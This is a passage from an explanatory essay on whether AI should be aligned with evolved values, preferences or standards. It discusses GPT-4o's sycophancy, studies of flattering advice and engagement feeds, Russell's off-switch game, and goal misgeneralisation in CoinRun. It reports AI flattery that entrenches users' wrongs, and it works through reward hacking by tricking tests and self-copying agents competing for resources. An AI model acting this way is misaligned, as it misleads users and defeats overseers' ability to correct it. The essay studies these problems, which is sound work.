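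Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had liked it, and later called that decision wrong. The users' approval was weak evidence that the update was safe, because a liking for agreeable answers could have raised the update's scores in the user test just as it had in training.

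OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, posted a few days earlier, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who is more sceptical. He thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. It is hard to choose between these diagnoses because OpenAI changed several things at once, and neither of its posts reports how much of the flattery each change caused.

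### Experiments on flattering advice

Controlled experiments provide better evidence of what flattery does to people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common flattery is. They gave 11 AI models 11,587 prompts and found that, on average, the models explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of these. Some of the models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are no longer current, so the rates may differ for newer chatbots.

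The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read advice that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people recalled a real dispute of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model set up to do one or the other. The table shows how much endorsing advice, compared with critical advice, changed people's average answers on seven-point scales.

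| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, with advice labelled as human or AI (801) | Real dispute, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the advice's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People therefore preferred the advice that made them less willing to repair the relationship. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose advice had endorsed them.

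We can use the live chat to check whether 60% was a reasonable figure for the flattery calculation. Judging by the margin of error in the results, if we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the endorsing model would give the higher rating about 59% of the time. (This is a rough estimate that treats the ratings as normally distributed. Raters who saw both answers side by side might choose differently.)

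In the second experiment, people trusted the advice less if they believed an AI had written it, but it affected their judgement about as much. Whether its tone was friendly or machine-like also made no significant difference to how right they felt. Cheng and colleagues report that people often described the endorsing models as "objective" or "fair".

The experiments had no neutral adviser, so we can't tell how far endorsement made people stubborn and how far criticism made them conciliatory. Some of the people in the live chat may have been right about their disputes, in which case the endorsing model did them no harm by agreeing. The researchers measured what people intended to do just after the conversation, and someone who felt vindicated then might still apologise a few days later.

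### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies rank posts by how likely a user is to engage with them, for example by replying or watching a video. This amounts to serving people's revealed preferences. Ziv Epstein, who researches social feeds, told Stanford (2026) that platforms use engagement because it is easy to measure, and in effect equate it with values.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tests whether users want what the ranking gives them. In February 2023, the researchers collected tweets for 806 Twitter users. For each user, they took the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. A browser extension hid the tweets during collection. Users then rated them in random order, without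 labels showing which list each came from. Because people choose whom to follow, the list of recent tweets controls for at least some of their deliberate choices.

The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the tweets normally vary). They were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they left users feeling worse about that side. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm chooses their tweets. But when Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these, the users didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm had picked.

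In an exploratory part of the study, Milli and colleagues also built a third list from the tweets each user said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's list, but it may have given people more posts that agreed with their existing views. Survey answers can also mislead, since people may not like to admit they enjoy an angry post. Still, the study shows that two reasonable ways of measuring the same people's preferences can lead to quite different feeds.

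Another approach is to decide in advance that some content should count for less. Northwestern (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers built a feed that demoted people who post constantly and posts likely to be toxic, and promoted posts likely to start a constructive conversation. The feed reduced people's exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. The researchers decided that toxicity is bad rather than inferring it from users' clicks, though users may well agree.

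### Requests that comparisons leave out

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed a survey in which 1,500 people wrote a few sentences, in their own words, telling an AI how to behave. The most common request was for truthfulness, at 49%, followed by being helpful and friendly, at 23%.

Even people who asked for the truth wanted different things. Some wanted the consensus of experts, and others wanted every side of the question so they could decide for themselves. A few wanted facts that were unpopular or that they thought others would censor. People also disagreed about whether an AI should seem human. Of those who mentioned this, 57% wanted it, 33% didn't, and the rest had mixed feelings. Many requests had conditions that people can't express by choosing between two answers, such as a ban on abusive language unless the user asks for it.

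The people in the survey also chatted with AI models and chose between their answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of these conversations and found 12 answers with factual claims, of which 9 contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Two cases are far too few to show how often this happens, but it would be easy for a reward model to learn the wrong lesson from such choices. Suppose that raters always reject an error if they notice it, but notice only 20% of errors. When they don't notice, they pick the answer with the error 65% of the time because it sounds more confident. Then they pick the accurate answer

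0.20 + 0.80 × 0.35 = 48% of the time.

With λ equal to 0.1, a chatbot that starts at 50% will end up giving the answer with the error 69% of the time, even though every rater values the truth. (The numbers are invented.)

The survey has its own weaknesses. Respondents spent a median of 13 minutes on about 20 questions, so their answers reflect what came to mind first. All were English-speaking crowdworkers, and two people who independently sorted the answers into values agreed only moderately.

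Alignment papers seldom address these distinctions. For their audit, Smart and colleagues collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024, sorted them by citations, and kept 94 that treated values as a central topic. Two annotators answered 13 questions about each paper, including whether it defines values, whose values it refers to, and whether it treats them as preferences or as principles. About 74 of the 94 papers leave values undefined, and about 77 use preferences in place of values. Only 9% base values on principles, and 91% don't specify whose values they refer to.

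The audit also found that 87% of the papers use utility maximisation. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because maximising a reward is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers and called definitions of value alignment "diverse and often shallow". Their review can't confirm how often papers leave the term undefined, because they selected papers that tried to define it.

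Neither review shows that vague definitions have made any AI system worse. A team with an excellent definition of values would get the same chatbot as a team with a vague one if both trained it on the same comparisons.

### What better preference data could repair

Some of these failures come from asking the wrong people or asking at the wrong time. If raters had the time and tools to notice 60% of errors instead of 20%, they would pick the accurate answer 74% of the time, and the ideal optimiser would almost never give the other answer. A company could learn what a wider range of people prefer by recruiting a wider range of raters.

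Companies might also be able to fix flattery. Suppose a company asked people a month later which advice they were glad to have received, and only 30% chose the flattering answer. With the same formula and the same penalty, the chatbot would flatter people in about one in 5,000 answers. So the method exaggerates whichever preference the company measures, and has no built-in bias towards flattery.

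Other failures would be harder to repair this way. For example, flattery may change the person who judges it. People in Cheng's experiments trusted the endorsing model more and became surer that they were right. If that lasted a month, people would still favour flattery in the delayed survey. The experiments don't show whether it would last.

More data from Anna also wouldn't protect her aunt. Anna might be glad for years that the chatbot took her side, while her aunt would have liked an apology. The company could ask people like her aunt as well, but it would then have to decide how much their answers count, and it couldn't work that out by collecting more comparisons. Letting each user choose a chatbot's personality, as OpenAI has proposed, would help when people differ only in taste, but it wouldn't settle a disagreement about whether a chatbot should help someone deceive a third person.

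Absolute rules don't fit well into a reward model either. Some people in the survey wrote that an AI should never do certain things, such as recommend anything underhanded. A reward model can represent such a rule only as a deduction from an answer's score. If an answer loses 2 points for including a lie but gains 2.5 because the lie pleases the rater, it scores higher with the lie than without it. Engineers can make the deduction enormous or add a separate rule, but they would have to base that decision on something other than the raters' choices between answers.

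A defender of preferences could reply that all of these are preferences too. Anna may prefer a chatbot that never flatters her, even though she would pick the flattering answer if she saw the two side by side. On Hausman's definition, a preference takes in everything that matters to her, and a rater's quick choice between two answers rarely does. The mistake would then be treating a hasty ranking of answers as a considered ranking of chatbots. That seems right about much of the flattery problem, and it suggests that companies should ask better questions. It doesn't help with Anna's aunt, whose claim to an apology doesn't depend on what Anna prefers. (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and argue that preferences shouldn't be the target at all.)

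### Whether a liking for approval evolved

Asking people to reflect may not stop them from liking agreement. Milli's participants may have agreed more with the tweets they said they valued than with the others, even though they had more time to consider those ratings than they usually take before clicking.

A liking for approval is plausibly an evolved value. Our ancestors depended on their neighbours for food and protection, so those who cared what their neighbours thought may have kept more allies. Approval was also useful information when it came from someone who could refuse to share food. If the liking did evolve, enjoying a chatbot's approval would be a mismatch much like enjoying artificial sweeteners, because a chatbot has no food to withhold and can approve of everyone.

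None of these studies tests that explanation. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people enjoy seeing themselves as good and having their opinions confirmed, which could be true whether or not selection favoured it. Milli and colleagues cite a proposal by Brady and others that people may have become biased towards prestigious, moral, emotional and in-group content for adaptive reasons, and that ranking algorithms exploit these biases. The results of Milli and colleagues fit the proposal, but they would look the same if people had learned the biases from their culture.

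In Cheng's second experiment, endorsement affected people's judgement about equally whether they thought it came from a person or an AI. We would expect this result whether people respond to approving words as automatically as the tongue responds to sweetness or simply judge the advice by its content. Better evidence for an automatic response would be that a liking for approval appears early in childhood and in very different societies, and that it is strongest for approval from people one depends on.

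Evolution also explains little about the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI's reward signals changed in April 2025 and human nature didn't. At most, an evolved liking for approval would explain why users' ratings favoured flattery.

If the liking did evolve, then by our working definitions the training would have served an evolved value very well but worked against an acquired one, such as Anna's love of honesty. It would therefore be wrong to say that the training captured preferences and missed values. Knowing that the liking evolved could help engineers guess which features raters will reward too much. But they would still have to check each guess by comparing what raters choose at first with what they endorse later, and that check is the same wherever the liking came from.

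## Should AI be aimed at evolved values, at preferences or at something else?

Suppose Anna's quarrel with her aunt gets worse. Since the cancelled visit, her aunt has been telling the family that Anna is selfish. Anna is furious, and asks her assistant to write to her twelve cousins that her aunt once went bankrupt. This is true, but her aunt has kept it secret for twenty years.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel lists six things a designer could align an AI system with. Here is how each might apply to Anna's request, an example Gabriel does not use.

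| What the assistant serves | What it might do |
|---|---|
| Anna's instructions | Send the message as she asked |
| Her intentions | Write something that wins the cousins over, and leave out the bankruptcy if it would make her look cruel |
| Her revealed preferences | Send it, if she has often sent such messages and never tried to take one back |
| Her informed preferences | Hold the message until morning, if she would want that once she was calm and knew how her cousins would react |
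| Her interests | Steer her towards peace with her aunt, if that would be best for her, whatever she wants |
| Moral values | Refuse to reveal the secret, if doing so would wrong her aunt |

Anna can easily check whether an assistant followed her instructions. The further down the list a target is, the more the assistant relies on a theory about her or about morality, and the less likely she is to catch its mistakes. But only the last target protects her aunt for her aunt's own sake. Gabriel favours this target, though he thinks people who disagree about morality need a fair way to choose the principles.

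### Shared evolved values

A designer could use evolved values to define "values", although they aren't on Gabriel's list. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley imagines an AI that is already well enough aligned to want to learn human values and asks for a definition of them. He would answer that they are the adaptations that shape which outcomes people want. Some of these adaptations serve a person and their relatives, such as wanting all the money in every bank vault in town. Others are compromises that let people live together, such as accepting that most of that money belongs to somebody else.

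Dearnaley offers this as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Yudkowsky's AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and act on whatever they would then agree on. Nobody knows whether they would agree. But adaptations already exist, so scientists can study them without first settling what is morally right. Dearnaley admits that much of evolutionary psychology still consists of plausible stories that are hard to test, and claims only that the field gives the AI a definite subject to investigate.

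The definition doesn't rank every outcome. Take three possible futures: everyone dies, everyone lives in a society that puts individual rights first, or everyone lives in one that puts the group first. Shared intuitions rank both societies above extinction but don't rank them against each other. A utility function U is compatible with these intuitions if

U(x) > U(y) whenever shared intuitions rank x above y.

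Without ties, there are six ways to rank the three futures, and two of them are compatible. An AI could use either one, and would need some other reason to choose between them. (The three futures are an addition.)

Dearnaley's proposal doesn't cover differences in people's values, with one exception. If people who grew up in danger reliably care more about the group, that pattern might be an adaptation, in which case the AI would count it as a conditional value. Dearnaley doesn't say what should happen if 2–4% of people turn out to have different values for genetic reasons.

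He also wants the definition to explain when people's values lead them astray, as the love of sugar and fat does. He expects the AI to ask whether it should respect this taste, serve the tastes people would have if evolution had fully adapted them to modern life, or develop a better version of Ozempic, a diabetes drug that reduces appetite. He says that evolutionary psychology can't really answer this. He observes that societies mostly leave people alone when little is at stake, and use warning labels and social pressure when more is at stake. Most people want this, because they like sugar but don't want to die. If there is no easy fix, he would have the AI discuss with people what they would want if they knew more and thought faster.

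A commenter points out that this brings back part of the proposal Dearnaley set out to replace. Dearnaley largely agrees, but still thinks evolved values are a firmer place to start.

The AI's second option would alarm Maria. Someone fully adapted to a world with contraceptives would probably want children far more than she does, so an AI that served those hypothetical wants would work against her.

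Another commenter objects that values conflict, both within and between people, so an AI can't use them to determine what is right. Dearnaley replies that his definition covers only what nearly everyone shares. The commenter answers that, judging by politics, people split closer to half and half on matters they can't settle individually. If so, the definition provides the least guidance on the questions where an AI would need it most.

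The same commenter warns that ambition and a taste for dominance are human values too, and would be dangerous in an AI. Even an AI that shared our fondness for plants, the commenter adds, might start demanding them for its data centre. Dearnaley agrees that an AI shouldn't copy everything people want for themselves, and thinks it should want people to survive without wanting to survive itself. This is a good answer to the worry about copying, but an AI that serves people still has to decide whether to help an ambitious person dominate others.

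Tribalism is the hardest objection to the proposal. People seem to have evolved to favour their own group, and concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley replies that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons, it makes sense to treat the whole species as the tribe, and that the instinct to favour a smaller group is now maladaptive. The commenter points out that technologically advanced tribalists are destroying each other now. Dearnaley's argument for including everyone is sensible, but it's based on consequences. Accepting it means overruling a shared evolved tendency, so it can't be justified by the fact that the tendency is shared and evolved.

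The proposal doesn't cover Anna's request. The urges to hit back and to make peace are both plausible adaptations, and societies differ about when to follow each. Evolutionary psychology could still give her a useful warning. People's taste for damaging gossip may have evolved in small groups, where the victim could usually answer it the same day and the details would fade, whereas a message on twelve phones can last for years. But that gives Anna a reason to stop only if she cares about the damage.

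### Whether bodies have values too

If an evolved function is enough to make something a value, it's unclear why only the brain's functions should count. The body keeps its temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits and fights infections, mostly through mechanisms the person knows nothing about. Someone could argue that an AI aligned only with what people say and choose ignores most of what has evolved to keep them alive.

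There is a good practical case for giving AI systems information about people's bodies as well as their preferences. A self-driving car that is about to crash needs information about which impacts break a neck and whether its passenger has just had a hip replaced, in addition to the passenger's preference to live. Medical robots need similar information.

But an assistant can use facts about bodies without treating bodies as having values of their own. A dancer might want the car to protect her knees first, while a professor might care more about his eyes and hands. Their priorities differ even though their knees have the same adaptations.

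A body's evolved tendencies can also conflict with what the person wants. When people lose weight, their bodies tend to use less energy and their appetite tends to increase, which would have been useful in a famine. An assistant that served this tendency would help Anna regain the weight she had been trying to lose. Her doctor needs to understand the tendency in order to help her keep the weight off.

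### When an evolutionary origin is a reason for doubt

Some philosophers think that learning where our values came from should make us trust them less. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, and one species of baobab is in fact native to Australia. But you have lost your reason for holding the belief, because the pill would have worked whether or not it was true.

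The premises of an evolutionary debunking argument are that natural selection shaped our values and that selection doesn't track what is truly valuable. The conclusion is that our values are unjustified.

Suppose Anna strongly feels that her aunt deserves to be humiliated. If such feelings spread because ancestors who hit back were attacked less, they might arise just as often when nobody deserves anything. In that case, Anna's feeling isn't evidence of what her aunt deserves, though she still has ordinary evidence, such as what her aunt said and whether it was true. The disgust at ant larvae in Wentworth and Lorell's example was weak evidence for the same reason, since a reflex could have produced it whatever the eater valued.

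This is a local debunking argument, since it targets one kind of value. Dale and Saad list several others. Isaac Wiegman has tried to debunk our belief in retribution, and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial benevolence. François Jaquet targets our tendency to rank other species below our own. If any of these arguments succeeds, an AI built to serve shared evolved values would serve some that we have reason to give up.

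Global arguments challenge all our values at once. The philosopher Sharon Street presents a dilemma for realists, who believe that some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks. Realists might say that selection had no tendency to favour true values, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were true. Or they might say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truth about value. Street considers this bad science, because it's simpler to suppose that people who valued their children's survival left more descendants, whether or not there was any truth for them to grasp.

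An engineer who accepted a global argument couldn't avoid its conclusion by telling the AI to do whatever is truly right. Dale and Saad point out that choosing this instruction is itself a value judgement, so the argument applies to it too. But they consider global arguments the least plausible kind. When an argument would overturn so many of our beliefs, it can be reasonable to reject the argument instead. Most of us are more certain that a child's pain matters than of any theory about what selection could track.

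Street's own response is to reject realism. If what is valuable depends on people's attitudes, evolution can influence those attitudes without leading anyone away from an independent truth. Similarly, we would have different table manners if history had gone differently, but this doesn't show that we are wrong about the ones we have.

Explaining how a value evolved doesn't justify it. Selection plausibly explains both parents' love for their children and people's hostility to strangers, so if such an explanation made a value worth serving, an AI should serve both, and if it discredited a value, an AI should serve neither. We need other reasons to judge each value. Parents who learn why they love their children usually go on loving them and are glad to, and the children benefit. Someone who learns why he distrusts strangers may look for evidence that these particular strangers are dangerous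 and find none.

Anna's anger needs the same examination. If she simply wants her aunt to suffer, she isn't mistaken about anything, but if she wants it because she thinks her aunt deserves it, an assistant could fairly ask how she knows that.

Debunking arguments could matter to AI designers even if all of them are unsound. Dale and Saad warn that a system that seemed well aligned could become dangerous if it found one convincing and changed its values. They suggest testing systems with these arguments, because a system that such arguments can misalign is probably vulnerable in other ways too.

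### Preferences that the machine doesn't know for certain

The best-known case for aiming AI at preferences is in *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. By preferences he means how people rank whole future lives, taking in everything they might care about. On this view, a slice of cake is only weak evidence of what Anna prefers.

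Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people stop it. Russell and three colleagues analysed this in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Let U be how good an action would be for the person, compared with doing nothing. The machine doesn't know U. If it acts at once, it can expect E[U]. If it does nothing, it gets zero. If it asks first, and the person allows the action only when U is positive, it can expect

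E[max(U, 0)],

which is never less than the better of the other two.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that Anna will be glad she sent the message, which would be worth 5 units to her, and a 30% chance that she will bitterly regret it, which would cost her 10. Sending it now is worth

0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 10 = 0.5.

If the assistant shows her the draft and she always judges correctly, the expected benefit rises to 0.7 × 5 = 3.5.

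But Anna is furious and would approve anything tonight, so showing her the draft is worth only 0.5 again. By morning she might catch four out of five messages that she would regret. If waiting costs her half a unit, asking her tomorrow is worth

3.5 − 0.2 × 3 − 0.5 = 2.4.

So an assistant of this kind would suggest that she sleep on it. It needs only evidence that she tends to regret what she does when angry, not a theory of where her anger came from. (The message and its numbers are an addition.)

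This approach also leaves Anna in charge, which matters because anyone who claims to know people's "true" values can use the claim to overrule them. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that once a ruler believes people's real selves want something different from what they say they want, he can bully them and claim to be freeing them. An AI company could do something similar by accident if it decided that its users' deepest values were health and family, and quietly hid the messages and meals that didn't fit. Its users would find this hard to dispute, since the company could treat their complaints as evidence that they don't know their own values.

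The paternalism objection applies especially strongly to evolved values, because people have no special authority about how their tastes evolved. Maria can tell us whether she wants children, but an expert could correct her about what selection favoured in her ancestors.

However, always doing what people choose would sometimes let them down. Anna asked her assistant to keep cake out of the house, so it would break their agreement if it brought her cake as soon as she asked. Unlike the people under Berlin's ruler, Anna made the rule herself and can cancel it. A person may also have learned to want very little. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites the work of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on preferences that adapt to what is available. Someone who has never had a chance to study may say she doesn't want to. An assistant that took this as final would leave her without that chance, but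 enrolling her without asking would be worse. The assistant could tell her about a course, show her how she could afford it, and let her decide.

Changing preferences are a serious problem for Russell's approach, as he acknowledges. A machine that has to satisfy Anna's preferences could make its job easier by changing them. It might encourage the feud, because people in feuds want angry messages, which are easy to write. Schulz pointed out that utilities based on different preferences have no common scale, so we can't check whether she ends up more satisfied. We need some view about which changes are legitimate, and neither her old preferences nor her new ones provide it.

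Some people also want others to suffer. The economist John Harsanyi argued that such wishes shouldn't count, and Russell is inclined to let designers leave them out. Doing so helps Anna's aunt, and it's hard to object to. But the machine then no longer serves people's preferences as they are, because its designers have judged that some don't deserve to be served.

### Standards for a good assistant

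Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that this judgement about what deserves to be served should come first. They identify four claims behind what they call the preferentist approach:

1. People act, at least roughly, to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible, and a utility function can represent those preferences.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI systems should do the same.
3. An AI aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
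4. An AI aligned with many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

They dispute the first claim, arguing much as Sotala did that a bare preference leaves out the reasons behind it. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by several standards, such as kindness and honesty, then weighs those standards against each other if she can, and finally decides. The second stage sometimes fails, as it did for Walasek and Brown's hiring committee.

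Against the second claim, they argue that expected utility theory specifies how an agent should pursue its preferences but not which preferences are acceptable, so a cruel agent can satisfy the theory perfectly.

In place of the third claim, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should meet the standards appropriate to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a user wants, or that her wishes in one situation carry over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without claiming to know which is best. It lets her values change without manipulating them, and it respects other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it might try to dissuade an angry user who wanted to hurt somebody, and might refuse if she asked it to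 do the harm directly.

So a good assistant would probably offer to help Anna tell her cousins what happened with the visit, but decline to mention the bankruptcy. Like Russell's machine, it would try to calm her down, but it would also do so to protect her aunt. Unless Russell's machine also gave weight to her aunt, it might send the message once it was sure that Anna would never regret it. A good assistant would still refuse, because the message would harm her aunt just as much.

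Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that companies already do something like this without describing it correctly. When a rater says which of two answers is more harmless, she is judging them by a standard the company has set for its chatbot, and she may enjoy the other one more. This is true of much of the rating used in training. It's less true of the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI added before GPT-4o became sycophantic, because people can give a thumbs-up for any reason.

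The proposal depends on who sets the standards. In some places, people might expect a good household assistant to report a wife's movements to her husband. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise that social norms can be oppressive. They want the people a system affects to negotiate its standards, and they are drawn to more demanding views of fairness, on which nobody should have reasonable grounds to reject the result. Where people can't negotiate, an AI could follow the norms they would have agreed to. But someone would then have to predict what people would say in circumstances that never arise, which is the same weakness Dearnaley saw in extrapolated volition.

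Standards also need interpreting. Suppose Anna's aunt were asking the cousins to put their savings into her new business. They would then have a right to know about the bankruptcy, and a good assistant might help Anna tell them. An assistant that strictly applied a rule against revealing other people's secrets would wrongly refuse, so it has to understand what the rule is for.

A defender of preferences could say that we should choose whichever standards would best satisfy everyone's preferences, so preferences remain the goal. This argument has some merit, since doctors keep secrets partly because patients prefer it, and a general rule of confidentiality serves patients better than deciding each case separately. The two sides would then often agree about how an assistant should behave, but for different reasons. They would still disagree about its behavior if a cruel standard pleased enough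 people.

### Asking people what they would pay attention to

In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tested a way to collect values from the public. They treat a value as a criterion for choosing and describe it by what a person pays attention to when making a good choice of a certain kind. "Support my aunt" is too vague to count as a value, and "I'm against gossip" doesn't count because it is a position. A value might be paying attention to whether the other person could hear what you are saying without feeling ambushed.

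They recruited a representative sample of 500 Americans and gave them three questions that someone might ask a chatbot, chosen to be divisive, such as a request for advice about an abortion. A language model asked each person how the chatbot should respond and why, until it could write down a value. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another would have become wiser. The researchers combined these judgements into a network called a moral graph, which shows which values people consider wisest in which situations.

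About 89% of the participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't ranked highest. Values from people with relevant experience, including women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose in the graph, although nobody had told the participants whose values these were or designated anyone as an expert.

This is encouraging, because people who take opposite positions can sometimes recognise each other's reasons. But a process can seem fair and still reach a bad answer. The language model wrote the values down, so it may have made them sound wiser or more alike than they were. The test also covered only three questions and one country, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot on the results to see how it behaved.

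In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and other researchers argue more generally for "thick models of value". Such a model would represent values and norms with enough structure for an AI to tell a lasting value from a passing wish and apply that value in new situations. They think that a ranking of preferences can't do this and that a list of principles in ordinary language is too loose. They also want to apply these models to institutions, since an AI that faithfully serves a company can do harm if the company's goals are bad. The paper sets out a research programme with illustrations and doesn't yet show that thick models work better in practice.

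The method would mean interviewing Anna about what she would pay attention to if she handled this well. She might mention her love of honesty, which at first would seem to support sending the message, since the bankruptcy is true. Pressed a little, she might say she learned from her grandmother to tell people the truth to their faces, which would be a reason to phone her aunt. But the interviewer could also talk her into that answer, and it would be hard to tell from the transcript whether she had been talked into it or had reached it herself.

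### Systems that affect many people

Dale and Saad suggest that the right target depends on what a system can do. If a personal assistant can significantly affect only its owner, it may be fine to align it with her preferences, but a system that could shape the future of humanity shouldn't depend on any one person's wishes. Anna's assistant is somewhere in between. It can deliver her groceries without affecting anybody else much, but the message would affect her aunt and twelve cousins.

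Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that seems to show how to take everyone into account. Suppose that each person's preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and so do the AI's. Suppose also that they all agree about the probabilities, and that the AI prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

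Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal. Say that Anna would gain 3 units from the message, her aunt would lose 8, and each of the twelve cousins would gain 1 from seeing her aunt brought down. The total is

3 + 12 − 8 = 7,

so the AI would send it. With only four cousins, the total would be −1 and it wouldn't. The aunt's protection depends on the size of her family. (The example is an addition.) Leaving out pleasure in her humiliation, as Harsanyi would, fixes this case, but again only because somebody has judged which preferences should count.

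Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also have practical objections. An AI that tried to satisfy everyone's combined preferences would face the same problems of information and calculation as a central planner. No company or government with a realistic chance of building it would have an incentive to make it impartial, and whoever controlled it would have enormous power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer many systems, each with limits that the people it affects have agreed on. They also think some people should sometimes have more say than others. Copyright holders, for example, might get a veto over the copying of their work, even if most users would enjoy the copies. By the same reasoning, Anna's aunt might get a veto over the use of her secret.

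Dale and Saad favour what they call a parliamentary approach. In the usual version, each moral view gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be right, and the delegates bargain over what to do. If a debunking argument weakened a view, that view would lose some of its delegates but not all. For instance, retribution might have too few delegates to get the message sent, but enough to insist that Anna's aunt hear why Anna was angry. Someone would still have to decide how many delegates each view deserved, and people who believe in retribution would probably give it more than Dale and Saad would.

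## Do AI systems have values of their own, or only preferences?

Whatever target a designer picks, training might give Anna's assistant tendencies that nobody chose. If the assistant kept encouraging Anna's feud with her aunt, we would want to know whether it was only responding to her angry messages or had a more lasting tendency to do this, comparable to Anna's taste for sugar.

Heylighen argues that current AI systems have "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values". A living thing dies unless it keeps taking in food and repairing itself, and its internal selectors steer it towards what keeps it alive. A chatbot has neither this need nor these selectors. Data centre staff keep its computers running, and if the power failed, the program would stop without having tried to prevent it. Companies and customers kept the AI systems that were useful to them, so no system had to survive or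 multiply by its own efforts.

This is hard to reconcile with Heylighen's definition of values as systematic preferences. A chatbot that reliably recommends an apology over revenge has a systematic preference, so by that definition it has a value. Heylighen partly accepts this, since he also writes that AI systems have "implicit values" learned from human writing. His contrast therefore depends on the word "inherent", by which he means that an animal's values help it stay alive. Animals and chatbots do differ in this way, but we can't tell from that difference which tendencies will last. For example, Anna's love of honesty may outlast her taste for cake, even though it does little to keep her alive.

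Heylighen also infers that AI has no motive to dominate people. Animals that competed for food and mates evolved a drive to defeat their rivals, whereas AI systems had to please their users, so he expects them to be submissive and sycophantic. This rules out one source of a desire for control, but there could be others, such as the ambition in the human writing that language models learn from. Heylighen answers that published texts mostly condemn crime, so a model that continues a text plausibly will rarely propose one. He says a model asked to maximise paperclip production will never suggest using human bodies as raw material.

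That answer works best for a model that only predicts text. Companies then train their models with rewards, which can make a rare answer common. In the formula for the flattering chatbot, an extra reward of r multiplies the odds of an answer by e^(r/λ). Suppose a programming problem is too hard for a model, so every honest attempt gets a reward of 0, while a trick that fools the tests gets a reward of 1. If the model at first tries the trick once in 10,000 attempts and λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and the ideal optimiser uses the trick about 69% of the time. But training can't reward an answer the model never tries, so Heylighen may still be right about suggestions as outlandish as the one about human bodies.

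He makes an exception for AI agents that can copy themselves with variations. Selection would then favour the agents that spread best, and these might compete with people for electricity. They could count as having evolved values under our working definition, because their tendencies would exist for the same reason as Anna's taste for sugar.

### Training as an ancestral environment

On the opposing view, a system doesn't need to keep itself alive to have something like evolved values. A model may have a tendency because that tendency was rewarded in training, much as Anna has a taste for sugar because it benefited her ancestors. If the training situations shared some feature, the tendency may have been rewarded because of that feature and may persist after the feature is gone. We can call this a trained tendency.

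The sum we used for natural selection is also a rough guide here, if we replace fitness with reward and ancestral circumstances with training situations. If two tendencies earn the same reward in every training situation, the sum is zero and the rewards don't favour either one.

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues gave an agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin was somewhere else. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level.

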